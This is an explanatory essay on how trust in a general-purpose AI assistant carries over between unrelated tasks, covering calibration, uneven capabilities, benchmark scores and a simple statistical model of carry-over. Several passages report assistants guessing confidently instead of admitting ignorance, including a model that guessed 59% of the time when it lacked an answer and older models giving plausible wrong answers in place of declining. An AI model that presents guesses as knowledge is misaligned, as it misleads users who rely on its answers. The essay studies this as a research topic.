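# Carrying trust from one task to another when a single AI assistant does them all

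## The question of trust when one assistant does many tasks

A general-purpose assistant is a single AI system, usually a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people use for many unrelated tasks. Users learn what to expect of it mostly by using it, and the next task they bring is often of a different kind. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether success or failure on one kind of task changes how much people rely on the assistant for another, and whether it should.

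A freelance web designer might use one assistant for four tasks in a day. In the morning she pastes in a script that keeps crashing. The assistant returns a corrected version, and it works when she runs it. Later she asks for the date of a public holiday in a client's country. In the afternoon she has the assistant add up the thirty or so lines of her monthly budget. In the evening she explains that her landlord wants to keep part of her deposit because of a worn carpet, and asks whether he may do that and how she should reply. The assistant gives her a clear, orderly answer and a draft letter.

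By then she knows that the script runs, which is firm evidence about the assistant and probably tells her something about the tenancy advice. The assistant fixed the bug from her muddled description, so it can evidently work from a muddled description of a problem, as it must in the carpet dispute. But the advice also depends on the law where she lives, the wording of her lease and what counts there as ordinary wear, and a working script is no evidence that the assistant has any of those right. She would also see within seconds if the script still crashed, whereas a bad letter may look fine for weeks, and she may never find out that she had a better claim.

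She could treat each kind of task as a fresh start and give the script no weight in the evening. She could also assume the assistant has one level of skill and give the script full weight, but neither approach is plainly right.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People mean several things when they say they trust an AI tool. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that a speaker may believe the tool performs well, may believe it is sincere or "good" in some way, or may only mean that they use it and let it influence them. The sense that matters for the web designer is a person's expectation that the assistant will do a given task well.

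Some philosophers object that people cannot really trust a machine, because trust between people rests on good will and commitment, and a chatbot has neither. On their view, people merely rely on a chatbot, as they rely on a chair. This objection does not apply to trust in the narrow sense, since people can expect a chair to hold without believing it has good will.

Reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or ignores the output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. The designer might think the holiday date and the tenancy advice equally likely to be right and still check only the advice, because a wrong letter would have worse consequences for her. Everett and colleagues collect cases in which people rely on AI less or more than their stated trust would suggest. Some people report that they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the risk seems high. In one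 cross-cultural preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they shifted their judgements about as much on the advice of either. A questionnaire about trust is therefore an unreliable way to predict what someone will do with an AI's answer.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust on a task and the assistant's actual success rate on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant gets 90 in 100 such code repairs right and 60 in 100 tenancy questions. If the designer expects 60 on tenancy, she is well calibrated even when she gets one of the 40 wrong answers, though knowing the rate doesn't tell her which answers are wrong. Calibration also has to be judged separately for each task. Someone who expects 75 in 100 from the assistant on everything is right about the average of these two tasks but 15 points off on each.

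### Carry-over and misgeneralized trust

Carry-over is a change in trust on one task caused by what a person saw on another. Suppose the designer began the day expecting the assistant to answer 60 in 100 tenancy questions well. The script ran, and by evening she expects 80, a carry-over of 20 points, although she still hasn't seen any of the assistant's legal advice.

Misgeneralized trust is carry-over that makes trust on the second task less accurate. Let *s* be the assistant's success rate on that task, and let *t* and *t′* be the person's trust before and after. The carry-over is *t′* − *t*, and it is misgeneralized when |*t′* − *s*| is greater than |*t* − *s*|. The designer's carry-over is misgeneralized because the gap between her trust and the success rate grew from 0 to 20. If she had started the day sceptical, at 30, and the same script had moved her to 50, the gap would have shrunk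 from 30 to 10 and the carry-over would have made her trust more accurate. Whether carry-over is a mistake therefore depends on the person's initial trust and the assistant's success rate on the second task.

Trust carried over from another task can be too high or too low. With her trust at 80, she sends the letter as drafted without ringing a tenants' advice line, and so relies on the assistant where it is weak. Suppose instead that the budget total comes out wrong and she catches it against her bank statement. Her trust in the assistant's code repairs drops from 90 to 50, and the next morning she spends two hours on a bug that it would very likely have fixed in a minute. She has avoided the assistant where it is strong. Automation researchers call the first pattern misuse and the second disuse. Disuse is easier to overlook, because a bad letter may draw a reply from the landlord's solicitor,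 but she never finds out that the two hours were unnecessary.

Users seem to trust an assistant more for some tasks than others, but their trust in one task also seems linked to their trust overall. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. The students gave ChatGPT their highest trust ratings for coding and summarising and some of their lowest for generating citations. Yet confidence in its referencing was the strongest single correlate of overall trust in ChatGPT. The correlation does not show the direction of influence. Students who thought the citations were sound may have come to trust the whole system, or students who trusted the whole system may have rated every task a little higher.

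One of the four students Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed described something closer to carry-over. He had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist. He concluded that he could not trust it "for more complex situations", which include much more than references. Whether that was a sensible correction or an excessive one depends on how often ChatGPT gets those other situations right, which a survey of attitudes does not measure.

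### Why research on automation mostly left the question aside

Researchers have studied trust in machines for decades. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) traces this work through aviation, driving and clinical decision support, where both too much trust and too little proved dangerous. In a classic model from this research, operators compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in their own ability, and tend to hand over the job when their trust is greater.

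One figure for trust is enough in that model because the machine does one job. An autopilot's record of holding altitude is evidence about the same task the pilot will next rely on it to do. As the pilot watches it for more hours, their trust should move closer to its real reliability, although Biswas and colleagues note that people's estimates tend to lag and that a few visible errors can lower trust more than they should. The question of carrying trust from one task to another hardly arises because there is no second task.

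Biswas and colleagues find that later work on AI mostly kept the same approach, testing explanations, displays of uncertainty and the effect of a user's expertise, typically within a single task or domain. This approach doesn't fit a general-purpose assistant, which someone may use every day for a year and then give a task they have never seen it do. In their own experiment, which appeared in April 2026, each participant worked with one simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. To their knowledge, it provides the first systematic evidence on how beliefs about accuracy change when one assistant does several tasks.

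Older, related work looks at trust that spreads between different systems. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had met one poor algorithm became less willing to use other, unrelated ones, and another by Manoli and colleagues in which harmful behaviour by a single AI lowered people's trust in AI systems generally. If people do not keep separate products apart, they may well not keep tasks apart inside one product. A fault in one company's software is poor evidence about another's, but some carry-over between code repair and tenancy advice is reasonable when one assistant does both, because both come from the same system. The subject here is trust that moves between tasks within one assistant, and only trust in its performance, not what Everett and colleagues call moral trust, the belief that a system is ethical and sincere.

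### How many kinds of task people bring to one chatbot

ChatGPT has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and they use it for many kinds of work. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming made up a fairly small share.

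Outside researchers have since found a similar spread using a different method. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations, dating from December 2022 to February 2026, from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to share their complete ChatGPT histories. Practical guidance accounted for 28.8% of the conversations, seeking information for 22.0%, writing for 21.5% and technical help for 8.5%. The participants were paid online micro-workers, and two thirds were men, so the percentages don't represent the four countries' populations.

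These categories also hide much of the variety that matters for trust. "Seeking information" covers the meaning of a symptom, celebrity trivia and points of law, and an assistant could be good at one of these and poor at another. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software to group the conversations without preset categories, they found between 36 and 53 topics per country, including health, Urdu–English translation, religious questions and ways of earning money online.

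Totals like these seem to come partly from people who use the assistant for several kinds of work, not only from specialists who each use it for one. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version, and uses an automatic classifier to sort them into 60 task categories. Within a single week, more than half of active users asked for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half for technical digital work. Large shares also asked for help with legal work, data analysis, or finance and tax. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many people must have brought more than one kind of work to the assistant that week. OpenAI's own staff and paid contractors produced the figures, which cover one product.

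The range of tasks also widens with time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of individual accounts opened from October 2025 onward. Six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days, as sorted by a classifier with 53 categories. The count is cumulative, so it can only go up. OpenAI also reports the ratio without the underlying numbers, so a rise from three kinds to six would look the same as one from ten to twenty. Still, users have no experience with the assistant on a new kind of task, so any trust they bring to it comes from somewhere else, and the tasks they have already tried are an obvious source.

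### The jagged frontier

This would matter less if an assistant were equally good at every kind of task. A single number could then summarize its capability profile, meaning how often it succeeds on each kind of task, and the designer's script would be a fair sample of the rest. In practice abilities are uneven, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a Harvard Business School working paper about an experiment with management consultants, gave this unevenness the name that has stuck, the "jagged technological frontier".

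In the version that *Organization Science* published in March 2026, Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain the image of the frontier, the boundary of what AI can usefully do. If a line joined tasks that look about equally hard to the people who do them, the frontier would cross back and forth over it. Two tasks that seem equally demanding, and may even belong to the same piece of work, can therefore fall on opposite sides of the frontier. Their examples are idea generation, which was easy for AI, and basic mathematics, which was hard for some language models although it looks like something a machine would do well. The examples date from the systems of that period, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that the frontier keeps moving.

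"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" counts a task as inside the frontier if people do it better with AI help and outside if they do it worse. Another common approach, simpler for questions of trust, is to ask whether the assistant itself does the task well. The two usually agree, but the assistant can do a task badly without making people's results much worse, since a person who spots a bad answer and discards it loses little more than time.

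Users also cannot easily see where the frontier lies. Dell'Acqua and colleagues give several reasons, including that models acquire abilities nobody deliberately built in and that their wrong answers are plausible. Because the frontier does not follow apparent difficulty, the designer cannot assume that a task is fairly safe to hand over just because it looks no harder than repairing her script. A question about a worn carpet can look easier than the script and still lie outside the frontier.

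## How uneven assistants' abilities are, and why

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave basic mathematics as an example of a task that some 2023 language models did badly. Mathematics is now among the best models' strongest subjects. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many academic fields, even though it could use tools. The table adds a few more of its scores, next to those OpenAI lists for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic.

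| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific research tasks on a computer | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many fields | 57.2% | 65.0% |
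| AutomationBench | Complete business workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% |

### Comparing scores across tests

A percentage score depends on which questions the test's builders chose, so the table does not show that Astra is 40 points better at mathematics than at general expert knowledge. Builders tend to choose questions that current models fail, since a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a 206-task test of professional work that their firm, SemiAnalysis, launched on 1 November. The best model that day scored 12%. That does not mean it fails at 88% of professional work, because the test covers only fields where the builders expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out others, such as government and real estate.

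The people who build tests also change them. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, revised its test of factual knowledge. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and rewrote ambiguous or faulty ones. Scoring rules also differ between tests, and some give partial credit. Scores on the factual test run from −100 to +100, and the best at the time was 54, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported.

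Even one model's score on one test can vary with the set-up. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a model finds its way in unfamiliar environments, depending on the software that connected the model to the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for a newer model, lists Astra at 68.1% on the scientific research tasks where OpenAI gives 64.6%. For reasons like these, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn readers to compare scores only within a single test.

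Comparisons of that kind still show unevenness. Astra beats Fable 5.1 by about 10 points on FrontierMath and trails it by about 8 on Humanity's Last Exam. If the two models differed only in general ability, the better one would lead on both tests, however hard each test was. So at least one of them must be relatively stronger in some subjects than others.

Newer models are uneven too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on a composite of tests but no higher on Artificial Analysis' coding index. Its accuracy on factual questions was the second best of any model, but at its highest effort setting it guessed 59% of the time when it lacked an answer. Someone who has seen it answer several obscure questions correctly could easily mistake a guess for knowledge. Kan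 and colleagues rank it first on GDPx, with 19.3%, but call it bad at software engineering.

Models from different companies may be uneven in roughly the same way. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found profiles with similar shapes but different overall levels. General knowledge, language and social understanding were near the top, while planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were near the bottom. However, *ReLE* (2026), which evaluated Chinese models across 22 dimensions, found that performance in one domain, such as language, was a poor predictor of performance in another, such as reasoning. The two findings cannot both be fully true, because if all models had profiles of the same shape, a model that was ahead in language would also be ahead in reasoning. The two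 projects tested different models and divided ability up differently, which may account for the conflict. Some of the unevenness in *ReLE* also has little to do with ability. General-purpose commercial models scored 62.4 on tool use, against 74.8 for specialised agent systems, partly because their replies were too long or did not use the required format.

### Where the unevenness comes from

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, and it learns most about what people write about most. Programmers have posted vast numbers of bugs and fixes online, but far fewer people have written about how one country's tenancy law treats worn carpets. Margondai and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a language model whose predictions match the statistics of its training text must sometimes invent facts, specifically rare ones. Unfamiliar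 writing also causes trouble. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade pupils' short answers, lists children's spelling among the likely reasons for the systems' mistakes.

In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can easily check success, for example by running a repaired script against a set of tests or comparing a number with the known answer, millions of times over. No program can judge as reliably whether a letter to a landlord is good advice, so models get less of this practice on such tasks, or get it with a cruder measure of success.

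Scoring also encourages guessing when a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, because a guess can't lower the score. Margondai and colleagues cite research that finds this incentive in common training and testing methods. It would help to explain why a model as knowledgeable as GPT-6.2 Astra guesses so often.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a more general theory, which treats training as a fixed budget of small adjustments that the training goals and data spread unevenly over the model's capabilities. Improving one capability then leaves less of the budget for another, unless the two share enough structure that progress on one also helps the other, as code repair and tenancy advice may do. The results are mathematical proofs about a simplified model of training. Testing them on a commercial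 assistant would require details of its training that companies rarely publish.

Another cause is how models take in text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or a few digits, and gives the model a number for each one. The model can therefore learn what a word means while getting only indirect information about its spelling. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models puzzles that required finding words that fit rules about their letters. The models missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although over 80% of people found them. Tokens are a plausible cause, but the researchers point more broadly to limits of capacity or training and to shared biases in which words models retrieve.

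Tools improve an assistant's performance on some tasks but not others. An assistant that can run code can add up a budget with a short program instead of doing the arithmetic unaided. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Anthropic figures that the software company Vellum reproduced. The accuracy of the web designer's total may depend on whether the assistant used a tool that day, which she may not notice.

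What looks like one assistant can give answers of uneven quality because a different model sometimes answers. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5.2 redirect many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Kan and colleagues note that such safety filters lower the overall GDPx scores of both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Finally, small errors add up over long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and a single failure spoils the result, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step task only about 37%. Real assistants do better when they notice and repair their mistakes, and worse when one mistake leads to the next. Margondai and colleagues describe a simulated business in which every model tested had some runs that fell into loops it could not escape. They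 also cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those were older systems, and current ones can work for much longer, but the reversal shows that a judgment of an assistant can depend heavily on the length of the task.

Assistants show a similar weakness when even short tasks are repeated. One test asks for figures from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It failed at least once on each of the other questions, so one correct answer would not have guaranteed another to the same question.

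### Whether models fail on what people find hard

Uneven abilities would be easier to work around if models failed mainly on the questions people find hard. Researchers call the degree of this match "difficulty concordance." If it were perfect, anyone who had seen an assistant solve a hard problem could safely give it an easier one of the same kind.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested successive models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, on tasks such as addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. The models made more mistakes on items that people expected to be harder, but they were not dependable even on the easiest ones. Larger models with more training in following instructions improved mostly on hard items. They also declined fewer questions and more often gave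 plausible but wrong answers instead.

Those models are long out of date, and later measurements are mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is from which models get it right. On most of the datasets, these estimates had little or no positive correlation with human measures of difficulty, including experts' ratings of questions as easy, medium or hard. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* similarly reports that the items on which human graders disagreed were not reliably harder for AI graders. But graders may disagree only because the marking scheme is vague, so their disagreement is a weak measure of difficulty. In the word puzzles, models resembled one another in what they found difficult more than any of them resembled the human solvers, although the two comparisons used slightly different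 measures.

*The Shared Word* (2026) gives stronger evidence of concordance. It sorted 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. The model Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles that all three people had missed and 46.8% of those that all three had got right. The study measured difficulty by whether people solved a puzzle, which may be a better guide than their ratings of how hard a question looks. Even so, the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed. The researchers went through these by hand and could not find a single cause.

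The opposite mismatch, failing at something easy, is more dangerous for users. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) uses the term "ability inversion" for a model that is strong on advanced tasks but unreliable on basic ones. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) covers everyday questions that contain a trap. Its title refers to a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the driver needs to bring the car. Across 12 models, how naturally a question was worded had almost no relation to how hard it was for them (correlation −0.059), so natural wording is not a sign that a model will answer correctly. Whether people expect models to find easy what they find easy themselves is a separate question.

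### Whether the gaps are closing

Many weaknesses have disappeared quickly, which is some reason to think that unevenness is temporary. Margondai and colleagues argue that people keep real advantages but concede that these have been shrinking "benchmark by benchmark". One of their more durable examples was ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles on which the best systems scored under 5% when it came out in 2025. OpenAI now reports a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

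Anthropic's figures also suggest that abilities are becoming somewhat more even. On the eleven tests in its table that both versions took, Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 17.9% and 83.5%, a spread of 65.6 points, while Fable 5.2 scored between 41.3% and 89.3%, a spread of 48 points. Both versions scored lowest on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, where the score more than doubled.

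This evidence is weaker than it looks because Anthropic chose the tests, which use different scales. A score of 83.5% also has less room to rise than one of 17.9%, so the spread of scores on a fixed set of tests will tend to shrink as models improve. Harder tests then widen it again, as GDPx did.

Improvement doesn't always reach every task, either. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, scored 2 points higher overall than its predecessor but 3 points lower on coding. The main reason was a 14-point drop on one test, where the new version more often left key facts out of its answers. A user who had correctly learned what the old version did well would have been wrong about the new one. The study of eight abilities gives another reason to doubt that abilities become more even as systems improve. Its stronger systems scored higher than the weaker ones but had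 much the same relative strengths and weaknesses. However, the study compared different systems at one time, so a single company's models could still become more even from one version to the next.

Users would benefit from higher success rates even if the unevenness remained. If an assistant got 99 in 100 answers right on its worst task, a person who trusted it equally for everything would rarely be harmed. Current models fall far short of that on factual questions they can't answer, where even GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than not. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively when people can't tell where it is reliable.

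## How far one task should change expectations of another

A person who can't tell where an assistant is reliable can still look at how it did on earlier tasks. A simple statistical model can roughly estimate how much those results should change expectations of the next task.

### Shared and specific ability

Suppose an assistant's accuracy on a task, in points out of 100, is the sum of three numbers. The first is the usual level for that task, meaning how well assistants typically do it. The second, *g*, is how far this particular assistant lies above or below the usual level on every task alike. The third, *s*, is how far it lies above or below on this task only. For code repair (A) and tenancy advice (B):

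accuracy on A = usual level for A + *g* + *s*(A)

accuracy on B = usual level for B + *g* + *s*(B)

Suppose the web designer knows the usual levels but not *g* or either *s*. She expects each of these three to be zero on average, with some variance. She also assumes that they are independent and that the two specific parts have the same variance.

Now she learns that the assistant's code repairs are 10 points better than usual. She knows that *g* and *s*(A) add up to 10, but not how much each contributes. Her best guess divides the 10 points in proportion to the two variances, because the number that varies more is the likelier source of a large surprise. Only the part she assigns to *g* says anything about tenancy advice. So:

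change in belief about B = var(*g*) / (var(*g*) + var(*s*)) × change in belief about A

The standard formula for predicting one quantity from another gives the same result. It divides their covariance by the variance of the known quantity. A and B have only *g* in common, so their covariance is var(*g*), and the variance of A is var(*g*) + var(*s*). The rule is exact if the parts are normally distributed and is otherwise the best straight-line prediction. It also holds when her evidence about A is partial, as long as that evidence bears on B only through A.

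If the shared part has a standard deviation of 10 points and the specific part 20, the variances are 100 and 400, so the shared part's fraction of the total variance is 100/500, or 0.2. Learning that code repair is 10 points better than she thought should raise her expectation for tenancy advice by 2 points. If the standard deviations are reversed, the fraction is 400/500, or 0.8, and the same discovery should raise it by 8 points.

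Only the difference between an assistant's performance and what was expected of it should affect expectations for another task. If assistants usually repair 90 in 100 such scripts and this one does too, its record on code is no evidence about *g*, however impressed she is. A justified adjustment can still be wrong for a particular assistant, because the fraction gives the adjustment that works best on average over many assistants, and any one of them may be unusually weak in tenancy law.

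### How little a few trials show

The designer never learns the assistant's true accuracy on code. She only sees some scripts run and others crash, and after a few scripts she should adjust her estimate of that accuracy by less than the results seem to suggest.

Biswas and colleagues use the Beta–Binomial model as a benchmark for learning within one task. The model treats a person's starting belief as if it came from *n₀* imagined earlier answers. After answer number *t*, the belief should move by (outcome − belief) / (*n₀* + *t*), where a right answer counts as 100 and a wrong one as 0. A firmer starting belief has a larger *n₀*, so it should move more slowly.

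Both worked cases have a total variance of 500, or a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the designer starts out expecting 60 in 100 on code, that variance corresponds to an *n₀* of 3.8. One working script should then raise her expectation by 40/4.8, or about 8 points. The table extends the calculation to longer records and assumes she also starts at 60 for tenancy advice.

| Scripts that ran | Expected accuracy on code | On tenancy, if the fraction is 0.2 | On tenancy, if the fraction is 0.8 |
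|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 68 | 62 | 67 |
| 9 of 10 | 82 | 64 | 77 |
| 90 of 100 | 89 | 66 | 83 |

In the earlier example, her expectation for tenancy rose from 60 to 80 after one script worked. Given her starting expectations, the script should have raised her expectation for code by only 8 points, so no fraction of that change could justify a 20-point rise for tenancy. A crash would have been stronger evidence, because she expected success more than failure. It should have lowered her expectation for code by 12.5 points and for tenancy by 2.5 or 10, depending on the fraction carried over.

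With a fraction of 0.2, seeing more scripts soon stops improving her estimate for tenancy. Even if she were certain that the assistant repaired 90 in 100, her expectation for tenancy should rise only to 66. Experience with other kinds of task would help more, because the specific parts tend to cancel out while *g* stays the same. If she knows the assistant's accuracy on *k* different tasks, the fraction to apply to its average surprise is var(*g*) / (var(*g*) + var(*s*)/*k*). In the first case this gives 0.2 for one task, 0.5 for four and about 0.7 for ten. An assistant that beat the usual level by an average of 30 points over four unrelated tasks would justify a rise of 15 points on a fifth, which is more than any number of repaired scripts could justify.

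### A strong assistant or an easy task

A working script is slight evidence that the assistant is strong (a claim about *g*), but not that the next task is easy for AI (a claim about the usual level for that task). These two conclusions are easy to confuse. If an assistant solves a difficult equation, its user has some reason to expect more of it in general, but no reason to think that AI is good at finding short words to fit a pattern, even though that looks simpler. She would have to learn how well AI does this from the record of assistants on word puzzles.

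Researchers who combine test scores separate an AI model's capability from a test's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test, and places both on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single figure for a model's general strength. For any value of the index, Epoch AI can also calculate the expected score on each test, and these scores differ widely from test to test.

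A newcomer has more to learn from a first success because she also doesn't know how well AI usually performs. If a script runs, she may learn that AI in general is better than she had supposed. This uncertainty affects all tasks, so it counts as shared uncertainty in the formula and makes a larger carry-over reasonable. The script's success still gives her no reason to expect tenancy questions to be easier for the assistant than scripts.

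### Whether test scores rise together

Success on one task is stronger evidence of general strength when AI models that do well on one kind of task also do well on others. Test results can give a rough estimate of how strong that evidence is, because in this simple model the fraction var(*g*) / (var(*g*) + var(*s*)) is also the correlation between scores on A and B across assistants.

Across 15 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which means that the tests put models in much the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs of tests from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. As Epoch AI summarizes it, models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding and reasoning too. At face value, the designer should choose a value nearer to 0.8 than to 0.2.

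Other analyses look for a general factor, the single weighted average of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for twelve tests. Zhu also predicted scores on each of four tests modelled on paid work, such as terminal tasks and customer service, from each model's average on the other eleven tests. That average accounted for about 77% of the variance, but it always included the other three work tests.

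Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will score worse than one from 2025 on almost anything, so any two tests that include both will correlate. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every score, the first factor's share of the variance the tests shared fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though there were too few data to be sure that it really fell.

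*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) groups models by release date. The average correlation between scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding was 0.90 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 for those released in the next six months, and 0.43 for those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The last figure rests on only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Such a fall is plausible if companies had all been improving their models in the same way and then began to specialize.

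The lower figures apply to someone who knows she is using a current flagship model. She already knows the model is recent, but is still uncertain how it compares with others of its generation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, each led the other on some tests. Zhu similarly advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time. Someone who doesn't know whether a free chatbot runs on this year's model or one from three years ago has more uncertainty that is shared across tasks, so she can reasonably let one good or bad answer affect her expectations more widely.

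The fraction also depends on the pair of tasks. After Krakauer removed the time trend from scores on five tests, school arithmetic problems had a correlation of 0.90 with writing code but 0.47 with graduate-level science questions. In the raw scores, writing code had a correlation of 0.04 with a hard test of general knowledge. That estimate may rest on as few as five models, but this pair most resembles a script and a tenancy question.

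### Why tests may overstate the link

One reason to expect everyday tasks to have less in common than tests do is that a test score averages many questions, often on many subjects, so strengths and weaknesses on particular subjects largely cancel out. A question about worn carpets under one country's law is much narrower, so the assistant's strength or weakness on that subject should matter more.

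Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

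If a single ability underlies everything the assistant does, a script it repaired for the designer is evidence about how well it will handle carpets, as well as the subjects that companies test. If developers improve each ability separately, the script is evidence mainly about other tasks they have worked on, which may not include carpets.

Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent explanation. In its own larger collection of tests, the first factor captured only about half the variance. A second, much weaker factor separated models that were good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence, and the second factor was only borderline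 significant. A better test would be to check whether scores on an unusual subject that developers had not trained for still followed the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

### The argument for no carry-over

Some experimenters use a much stricter standard, under which a rational user judges each unrelated task afresh. In their experiment with one assistant and three tasks, Biswas and colleagues set the rational carry-over at zero and count anything above it as a bias. In earlier work on two languages, *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) apply a similar standard to an imagined journalist who finds that an assistant handles Spanish idioms badly. They hold that a rational writer would go on judging its English independently.

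The standard comes from the independence axiom of decision theory. If a person prefers gamble X to gamble Y, mixing the same third gamble into both in equal proportion should not change her preference. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) applies the axiom to delegation. Participants predicted how much water two fictional crops needed and could delegate either prediction to an AI. For some participants, the AI made systematic errors on one of the crops. Under the axiom, a person who would delegate the first crop when the AI is good at both should still delegate it when the AI is good at the first and bad at the second.

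That is hard to dispute, because it takes the AI's accuracy on the first crop as given. The axiom applies to choices between options with known odds, and it is compatible with learning about odds that are uncertain. Erlei and colleagues say the standard holds as long as what happens on one task has "no informative value" for the other. People who think expectations shouldn't carry over at all and people who think they should carry over to some degree can therefore agree about what is rational while disagreeing about whether the tasks are independent.

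The formula gives zero carry-over when var(*g*) is zero. This happens when the person already knows the assistant's general level, or when separate systems behind one interface do the two tasks. It also happened in the experiment of Biswas and colleagues, who fixed the simulated assistant's accuracy in advance at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about images. Its results on one task were therefore no evidence of how it would do on the next. A participant who knew this would have been right to start afresh on each task, but one who took the assistant for an ordinary chatbot had reason to carry over some trust.

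Performance on one task should also barely change expectations of another when the person has plenty of direct experience with the second. In the case with a fraction of 0.8, code repairs 10 points better than usual justify expecting tenancy answers to be 8 points better. If the designer has already checked ten of the assistant's tenancy answers, the same repairs justify an increase of about 4 points, and after a hundred, less than 1. Erlei and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose diagnostic AI is useful for common illnesses but less reliable for rare ones. She should keep using it for the common ones, and she can, because she has seen it diagnose them many times.

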